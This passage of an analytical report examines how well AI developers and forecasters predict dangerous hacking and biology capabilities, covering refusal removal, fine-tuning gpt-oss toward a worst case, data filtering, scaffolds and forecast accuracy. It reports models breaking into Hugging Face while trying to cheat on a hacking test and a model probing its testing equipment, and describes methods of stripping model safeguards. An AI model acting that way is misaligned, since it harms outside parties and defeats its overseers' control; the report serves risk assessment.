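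The four-month general lag that Epoch AI reports cannot fill this gap. GLM-5.2 almost matched the leading models on graduate-level science questions but trailed badly on exploits. In biology, the lag in dangerous ability could differ from the general lag by just as much, in either direction. A leading lab that found a dangerous biological capability in its own model would therefore have little basis for telling a health ministry how soon an open-weight model would have it too.

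## What changes when others modify a model or build on it

The comparisons in the previous section mostly used open-weight models as their developers released them. Outsiders can remove a model's refusals, train it for a particular task or put it inside a better scaffold, and the developer's own assessment may then no longer hold. Researchers have tried all of these changes in controlled experiments. A developer can predict the effect of removing refusals fairly well, because it can make the same change to its own model first. It is much less able to predict what the model will do inside a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

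### Training gpt-oss towards its worst case

In its August 2025 study of gpt-oss, OpenAI first produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general benchmarks. It then used reinforcement learning to train the model further in biology and hacking. It compared the results with its closed model o3 and, for biology, with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

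| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
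| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit | About the same on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The training helped much more in biology. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions that required long written answers because it refused to answer them, while the fine-tuned version scored above the roughly 20% that OpenAI estimates experts would get. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to the model using a browser and no longer refusing. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had created extra training material for that skill.

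Neither change made the model much better at hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, and even after training, 74% of the time the model didn't try to use the browser. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on the professional ones by less than the margin of error. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, a form of distillation, but this didn't help either.

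According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in either area. OpenAI then published the weights.

### What OpenAI assumed about the outsider

The study assumes an attacker who cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least $1 million on computing. That is at least 20 times the $50,000 fine-tuning budget in the earlier example. OpenAI also used the training system it had used for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could have matched. In these respects, the study probably overstates what most people could do with gpt-oss.

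OpenAI's study may understate the danger in other ways. OpenAI concedes its training data was fairly small and contained no examples of real flaws that software makers didn't yet know about. Its scaffolds were simple, although earlier research had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. It also did not add back the hazardous documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

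An attacker could also make more attempts. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. Someone could make that many attempts while searching a downloaded copy of open-source software for flaws, but would probably be noticed doing so on a company's live network.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to see how much it would add to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not fine-tune those other models, so it probably underestimated them. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the baseline for this kind of comparison keeps changing and that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. If every new open-weight model scored three points higher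 than the last on a test of dangerous capabilities, no single release would add much, but ten releases would add 30 points. OpenAI gave a similar warning in its own study and said that developers should also consider absolute risk.

The result also applies to only one model. In August 2025, OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below High for hacking, and about a year later Astra had reached Critical. Open-weight models have also improved at long tasks, which were gpt-oss's main weakness. A developer would therefore have to repeat the study for each major release.

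### Removing refusals from larger models

Removing refusals is the easiest modification to study, because it mostly reveals abilities that the model already has. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured its effect on Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They knew of no test that paired realistic questions about weapons with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous. They therefore multiplied two simpler measures:

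effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of mostly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the difference between accuracy multiplied by compliance before someone removes the safeguards and the same figure afterward.

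On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but the modified ones complied with up to 95%. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and largest models, accuracy multiplied by compliance would rise from 0.03 to 0.52 for the smallest, a gap of about 0.50, and from 0.04 to 0.81 for the largest, a gap of about 0.77. The measured gap also widened with model size.

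Accuracy hardly changed when Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards, so a developer can learn most of what it needs by testing a version of its own model that doesn't refuse. Testing only the normal version would be misleading, because most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, which would make the largest look about as safe as the smallest. The researchers found no public evidence at the time that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

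The measure is crude, and the study covers only two model families, both with fairly basic safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. The smallest Llama model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge, in which case the true gap grows even faster with model size than the measured one. The measure could also overstate the danger, because a model might answer dangerous questions less accurately than the harmless ones in the test.

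Modification can also damage a model. One of the two techniques lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models. The other left quality almost unchanged. An assessment that used only the first would underestimate how useful modified models can be to an attacker.

### Filtering the training data

A developer could try to leave little dangerous knowledge in a model for others to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. On one version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than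 chance.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material. The models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. This is a large improvement, but each attempt took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $85 at the earlier price of $2.50 per chip per hour.

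O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run more training steps. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP tests and their accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop an amateur, but the attacker OpenAI imagines could pay it.

The filtered models also did well on questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This supports the warning from Tse and colleagues that a search tool can supply what filtering removed. Another kind of safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no defence in the study withstood the combination of fine-tuning and supplied passages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a person can find the same passage with an ordinary search, the model may add little.

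Partial filtering may achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data from several sources when it trained gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut this way. The two studies used very different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can learn a subject well from fewer documents.

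Filtering may not work for hacking, which O'Brien and colleagues did not test. They suspect it works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Much hacking skill probably comes from ordinary programming and persistence on long tasks, and a developer can't remove programming from the training data without ruining the model for most customers. Moonshot's unverified results for Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this explanation, since removing cyber-related training material weakened the model's hacking only somewhat.

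### Measuring what a technique is worth

An outsider can also improve a system without changing the model's weights. To compare such improvements, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and would have needed compute C′ to reach that score without it, then

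compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test when it ran inside a scaffold that explored several solutions and learned from failed attempts. GPT-4 had only a simple prompt with a few examples. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times as much compute to train, so the scaffold improved results on that test more than a tenfold increase in training compute did. The scaffold considered five options at each of up to eight stages and called the model twice for each option, which made it about 80 times as expensive to run.

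| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on factual, maths and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| The programming scaffold described above | Over 10 | None | About 80 times |
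| Writing 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

These gains show another weakness of compute thresholds. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If a technique improved its hacking as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, it would hack about as well as a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but only the original training would count toward the threshold. Based on Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency gains, better training methods take a year to produce the same improvement, while a scaffold builder might achieve it in a few weeks.

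The figures are rough, and they now describe an early period. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers and ran no experiments of their own. A technique that helps on one task may not help on another. For instance, training a model to follow instructions was worth a factor of more than 3,900 on that task but brought no improvement on many other language tests. The study left open how much developers could gain by combining techniques, and whether the techniques would help larger models as much.

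### Newer estimates

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that pre-training improves the best models each year as much as a more than tenfold increase in compute would. With post-training techniques, including scaffolds, the estimate rises to more than thirtyfold, so the techniques would contribute roughly a factor of three a year. But nearly all the techniques used for the estimate date from 2022 and 2023, so it's a weak guide to 2026.

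More recent evidence suggests that later techniques don't improve every ability equally. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied thousands of versions of models released since 2022. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the highest scores that models could reach with the post-training methods of the time. They checked whether limits estimated from older models still held for newer ones. The error stayed below 2% on four of six benchmarks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising.

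The tests did not include hacking, so they do not show whether it behaves more like mathematics or like the stable benchmarks. But a computer can check an exploit as well as a mathematical answer, which makes both convenient for reinforcement learning. If hacking behaves like mathematics, a developer's worst-case estimate for an open-weight model will become outdated faster in that area than in others.

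Some evidence also suggests that scaffolds matter less for the newest agents. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested AI agents on machine-learning engineering and found that for capable models, complicated additions such as search trees and teams of cooperating agents brought little benefit and often made results worse. The paper attributes this to developers now training models while they use tools, so the models learn to plan and recover from mistakes without the extra software. If that is generally true, a lab that tests its model in a simple scaffold may miss less than it would have in 2023.

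### Two results on ARC-AGI

On the ARC-AGI tests, the same model can still score very differently depending on its scaffold, the software around it. The tests contain abstract puzzles and games, so a high score isn't dangerous in itself.

In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 3 February 2026) describes how an independent researcher took first place on the official leaderboard using existing closed models. His system scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model.

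The system produced up to 29 candidate answers to each puzzle, some by reasoning in text and others by looking at images or writing code. Three AI judges then read all the reasoning together, and each chose the two answers it rated best. This often selected correct answers that appeared only a few times among the candidates and that a majority vote would have rejected. On the public version of the test, the judges solved seven more puzzles than a majority vote and accounted for only 13% of the cost.

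The official run cost $38.99 per puzzle, and part of the gain presumably came from paying for so many attempts. Land also tried many ideas that failed. Results got worse when he gave the models detailed instructions on how to reason, and when he repeatedly asked them to improve earlier answers. His experience partly agrees with the finding that extra structure often hurts strong models, although generating varied answers and choosing well among them clearly helped.

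Land had developed the approach on older models during autumn 2025, and in December he assembled the final system with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. This timing matters for safety assessments because it shows that an outsider who already has a good scaffold can use it with a new model almost as soon as the model comes out. The lag of several months described in the previous section applies to developers who have to train a matching model.

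ARC-AGI-3 replaces the benchmark's earlier puzzles with games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard scaffold, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's models, which preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could build on its earlier work.

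Astra performed better with the adapter, and the whole test cost less: about $26,000 in the standard scaffold and $19,000 with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That was 34 points higher than its score with maximum reasoning in the standard scaffold.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official scaffold, but Sol solved all six in OpenAI's. Many news reports later compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which Sol had earned in the standard scaffold, so the gap between the models looked much larger than it would have in a like-for-like test.

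These results are consistent with the evidence that strong agents need little extra structure, because OpenAI's adapter mainly let the model keep its own reasoning, without specifying how to divide up the work. But a tester who used only the standard scaffold would have badly underestimated Astra. On this test, the developer knew best how to run its model, whereas on ARC-AGI-2 an outsider got much more out of the labs' models than they could achieve alone.

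### Small and combined models in security

Similar effects appear in hacking tests, though the evidence is weaker. AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding software flaws, tested small open-weight models on flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that these models recovered much of the same analysis, and argues that the expertise built into the whole system matters more than the model. According to AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity*, all eight small models, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, detected the best-known flaw, which was 17 years old and in the FreeBSD operating system.

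AISLE sells systems of this kind, and its test was much easier than Anthropic's. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that the small models received detailed context, including which parts of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* added that the models produced false alarms in 12 of 18 cases. At that rate, searching 1,000 harmless pieces of code would produce about 670 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one.

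AISLE answered part of this criticism with an automated scanner. In *System Over Model*, the company tested six models on both the flawed code and a repaired version, to see whether they would report a flaw that wasn't there. Fort also used the scanner to find the FreeBSD flaw with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, for under $100. *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside attempt to repeat this with two small open-weight models and about 50 files of code. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run cast doubt on that conclusion. The scanner evidently helps weaker models, but these results don't show that such models can reliably replace Mythos, especially since finding a flaw is usually easier than exploiting it.

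People can also get more out of models by combining them. In the earlier test of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1, V4-Pro was the weaker model by itself, but it helped because it approached the ten scenarios differently and broke into some systems that GLM-5.1 could not. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) reports that a full run cost $3.57 for V4-Pro and $129.24 for Opus 4.7.

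Land needed AI judges because his system could not check its answers. An attacker, by contrast, can often see whether an attempt has worked, so cheap extra attempts should be more useful in hacking than in most other areas. A developer that tests its model alone, a few times per task, will miss much of this benefit. Neither DeepSeek nor Z.ai could have learned the combined result by testing only its own model.

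### Known techniques and later ones

A developer can estimate the worst case for existing techniques by applying them to its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The estimate is informative as long as the imagined attacker has realistic skills, data and money. But nobody can test a technique that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.2 with every published scaffold before release and still missed Land's result, which depended on unfinished software and a competitor's model.

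The usual reply is that developers can leave a margin and retest later. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which a developer applies its safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. On the rough estimate that new techniques are worth a factor of three a year, a developer that tests every six months would need a buffer of about a factor of 1.7, while one that never tested again would need a factor of nine to cover two years.

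This works fairly well when progress is gradual. Anthropic could include the latest scaffolds in each of its regular Risk Reports and tighten its safeguards if the results got worse. Zhang and colleagues also found stable limits on most benchmarks, which suggests that a moderate margin could last for some abilities. But a single technique worth a factor of 10 on a dangerous task would bring two years of average progress at once, and many of the techniques in the 2023 survey were worth at least that much on some test.

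A margin in compute is also hard to translate into a test score. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, depends on how much a model helps a novice. Nobody knows how many points on a laboratory quiz correspond to a threefold increase in compute, or how much closer that increase would bring a novice to a weapon. Developers therefore have to choose the margin largely by judgement, and commercial pressure favours a small one.

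Repeated testing helps much less once a model's weights are public. The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad result by adding filters or restricting access, though it sees only its own part of a system that combines several companies' models. The developer of an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded, so it needs a larger safety margin before release, enough to last at least until a better open-weight model replaces the released one. Even then, the better model may be the old one with more training. GLM-5.3, for example, was made by further post-training an existing base model.

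Retesting a published model would still help defenders. If a new scaffold made an old open-weight model much better at finding flaws in hospital software, hospitals would want to know, even though nobody could withdraw the model. The developer is well placed to run that test, and so is anyone else with a copy of the model and enough computing power.

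## How forecasts and assessments fared when capabilities arrived

Nobody can test a model before it exists, so preparations for it have to rely on forecasts. A forecast can be wrong about how capable the model will be, when it will appear or who will build it, and which errors matter depends on who is using the forecast. A hospital that correctly expects better hacking tools by spring can repair its systems without knowing which company will release them, but a government that wants to test the model before release needs to know who is building it.

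### DeepSeek R1

The best-known surprise from outside the leading labs came in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach four months earlier with a preview of o1. On AIME, a difficult high school mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said the previous May that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China. The timing of R1 and the identity of its developer came as a surprise, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day. R1's level of capability should not have surprised anyone, since o1 had already reached it. DeepSeek had also released a preview of its reasoning model in November, which gave people who followed the company two months' notice.

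OpenAI had rated o1 a medium risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 at mathematics, but DeepSeek published no such risk assessment with it, so outsiders could not tell whether R1 also matched o1 in dangerous capabilities.

### GLM-5.3

In the joint British and American evaluation in late July 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine. A few weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported a score of 54.4%. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4%.

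The two GLM models share a base model, so all of the improvement came from post-training. Z.ai had the best possible access to the model, yet its model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), says that as the company scaled up this training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected".

Z.ai calls the new skill "emergent", which is only partly right. The company deliberately let the model practise finding security flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The surprise was the model's progress at building exploits, which DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says went well beyond Z.ai's goal of finding flaws because the training also happened to reward exploiting them. Z.ai had also been training the model on longer and more varied software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber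 defense*. The model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2% to 66.9%.

In April, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had described something similar in an interview with Fischer (2026), *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?* He said that Mythos had developed elite hacking skills as a by-product of its general intelligence and skill with software. Z.ai therefore had four months' public warning that a model that got better at programming might also get better at hacking. In this case, a leading lab's findings predicted the kind of capability that others would develop, but were little help in predicting how large the increase would be.

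The reported rise from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench may be somewhat inflated, because it probably compares the government testers' result with Z.ai's own. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the government testers' results to the decimal, and Z.ai describes its own test conditions only for GLM-5.3. Z.ai also counted an ability if GLM-5.3 showed it in any of three revisions of a task. If the governments scored their runs more strictly, part of the 30-point rise comes from the scoring.

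ExploitGym, a larger set of exploit-building tasks, allows a fairer comparison because Z.ai ran both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on it. GLM-5.3 solved 105 of 869 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while K3 solved 36 and 70. But Z.ai adjusted the time limits for each model's usual speed, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so GLM-5.3 could produce nearly three times as much text in the same period. GLM-5.3 had about 830,000 tokens in two hours, close to the 860,000 K3 had in six, and it still solved 50% more tasks. This suggests a real improvement, though Z.ai was testing its own model. The best closed model in the comparison solved 293 tasks in six hours.

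On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% and slightly ahead of the leading US models. The score rose much less even though CyberGym was closer to the skill Z.ai had trained for. However, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes CyberGym as practically saturated, meaning the best models have almost no room to improve.

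The result also shows how quickly a worst-case study can go out of date. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles in 2025, the model's scores hardly changed. A year later, post-training made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking, presumably because Z.ai started from a much stronger model and trained it on far more material.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security companies early access. It acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication. The model's Hugging Face page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Independent tests came only after the release.

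The developer and the date were easy to foresee, because AISI and CAISI had already tested GLM-5.2 and an improved version within a few months was the obvious next step. But everyone, including Z.ai, misjudged how capable it would be.

### Forecasts made after Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks its own models to find dangers, estimated that other AI companies would release models with similar abilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). He also said that month that the skills could be widespread in six, 12 or 24 months. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would catch up in six to 12 months.

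Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes a narrower prediction about open-weight models from Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. Hyperdimensional's *New Sages Unrivalled* was the most specific about who would come next, though it named countries rather than companies.

| Forecast | What would happen | When | Position in early December 2026 |
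|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperdimensional, April | Two or three US companies have the capability, then China | About six weeks, then "some time after" | Plausible for OpenAI, disputed for China |
| Stamos, April | Open-weight models match the best closed ones at finding flaws | About October 2026 | Roughly right on tests with known flaws |
| Graham, April | Other companies release similar models | October 2026 to October 2027 | OpenAI did so by July |
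| Graham, April | The skills are widespread | October 2026, April 2027 or April 2028 | Disputed |
| Anthropic, June | Many other companies have such models | December 2026 to June 2027 | Too early to judge |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made a jump comparable to Mythos's on Epoch AI's cyber index in July, three months before the start of Graham's range. This was foreseeable because Axios had reported on the day of the Mythos announcement that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. Graham made a good case for preparing early by naming six, twelve and twenty-four months, but nobody could show the longer forecast to be wrong before April 2028.

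For open-weight models, the measured lag of four to seven months gives a more precise prediction of early August to early November 2026, counting from 7 April. GLM-5.3 appeared near the start of that window. Its reported 54.4% on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview in July, which would put the lag at a little over four months.

However, AISI and Epoch AI had both warned against projecting the lag past Mythos, because Mythos was such a large jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models kept following the old trend four to seven months behind, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos, and would do so between March and June 2027.

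By the published scores, the simple projection did better than the cautious one. There are good reasons to hesitate before accepting this:

- Z.ai and CAISI tested under different conditions, and a gap of three points between their results means very little. Z.ai's own table has Anthropic's later model Fable 5 at 78.0%.
- "Mythos-level" has more than one meaning. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version, about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. An open-weight model would match the early version sooner.
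- Scores on public flaws may overstate what models can do with new ones. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or models may have seen material about the older ones in training.

The answer also depends on the skill. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network with 32 steps. Kimi K3 finished it once in ten runs about three months later, which was earlier than either projection. In the Vals and A Security tests in November, open-weight models came close to closed ones or beat them, but the tests probably included none of the strongest closed models. By December, open-weight models had arguably caught up with the Mythos of April at finding flaws and breaking into weakly defended networks, but it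 was still disputed whether they had caught up at building the hardest exploits.

Closed models had meanwhile improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench in early September, around when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

### A test that AISI expected to last

AISI is in a better position than almost anyone to forecast hacking ability, because it often tests models before their release and designs many of its own tests. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route of attack, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt.

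GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed. To succeed, a model had to recover a form of the administrator's password for the fictional company's research network. Help Net Security reported that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

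AISI had expected models to solve the network eventually but was wrong about when, and OpenAI was an obvious company to do it first. But the network tested was not quite the same as the one in the forecast. A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start, though still without passwords. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the models had in effect begun from "a position of assumed compromise". AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation.

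Zero Energy might have lasted longer if AISI had built it as planned. The mistake doesn't fully explain why it was beaten, since GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that specialists from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

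Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion than AISI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two organizations tested different targets, so both results can be right, but someone who read only Irregular's assessment would have been surprised by AISI's.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to have this capability during 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* attributes the same estimate to AISI. If open-weight models follow GPT-6 Astra, released in September, by the recent lag of four to seven months, they will have the capability between January and April 2027. Haigh's forecast also allows for that lag to double. He forecasts the date and the level of capability,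 but not which developer will reach it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. They used at least three previously unknown security flaws. The day after OpenAI reported the attack, Epoch AI asked whether people should have predicted it, and argued that the models' ability to carry it out was no surprise.

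The argument rests on tests from several organisations. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network. Irregular had seen GPT-5.6 Sol discover unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. In one ExploitBench run, Mythos had built a browser exploit that worked more reliably than the best human attempts. The models achieved many of these results by chaining several exploits, which is also how they got into Hugging Face.

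Epoch AI's argument is convincing about the ability, but it came after the attack. The tests existed beforehand, but none of the testers had publicly predicted that models would use unknown flaws against a real company that summer. Epoch AI agrees that the details would have been hard to predict.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for hacking, below Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The attack showed what a model rated High could help to do, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol too low, because a stronger model also took part and Hugging Face's systems may not have counted as hardened.

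Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and testing whether a model can break into a network when instructed doesn't show whether it would do so uninstructed. There had been one small precedent, when AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking task and the model tried to get into the testing equipment itself, setting off a security alert.

Ability is more useful than propensity for predicting what outside developers' models will do. A model that matches GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits can attack similar targets if someone tells it to. Whether it would attack them without instructions depends on how its developer trained it, and OpenAI's experience with its own models is little help in predicting that.

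Anthropic's experience also suggests that developers learn what their models can do by testing them, and not much earlier. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* repeats Graham's remark about Mythos that "within hours of getting the model, we knew it was different," so his team apparently did not know beforehand. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) read the company's August risk report as a sign that Anthropic found its models' abilities and risks hard to understand.

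### Expert panels and trend lines

Forecasters without special access have mostly underestimated AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, asked how models would do in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming contests. The median expert predicted 14%, but a model scored 33%. The comparison isn't exact because the benchmark adds new problems over time, so the forecast and the score may cover different sets.

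Similar errors go back several years. *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), by the Berkeley machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, reports that professional forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by the following summer. The best model solved 50%. In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the typical expert expected it would take until after 2030 for a model to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. When SecureBio, the non-profit that had also tested gpt-oss, ran the comparison, OpenAI's o3 already matched such a team.

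That last result concerns biology, where the lag between closed and open-weight models is largely unmeasured. If experts are wrong by five years about what the best closed models can already do, their estimates of when an outside developer will catch up can't be much better.

Fitting a trend line to past results avoids relying on anyone's intuition, but the line changes as new results arrive. When AISI cut its estimated doubling time for the length of hacking tasks from eight months to 4.7, the implied growth over a year rose from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI kept revising its forecasts upward during 2026, and progress still exceeded them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy"*. Updating a trend after each new model helps it describe the past well but makes its accuracy as a forecast hard to judge.

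Other researchers predict performance on difficult tasks from performance on general ones. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2025) first projected how the best models' ratings would rise on a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They then used the projected ratings to predict scores on agent tests, in which a model has to carry out a task with tools.

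The researchers predicted that at the start of 2026, an agent with a simple scaffold would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, and the best agents would solve 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was slightly high. It was still much more accurate than the panels' forecasts, perhaps because it looked a year ahead on a test where models were already improving steadily.

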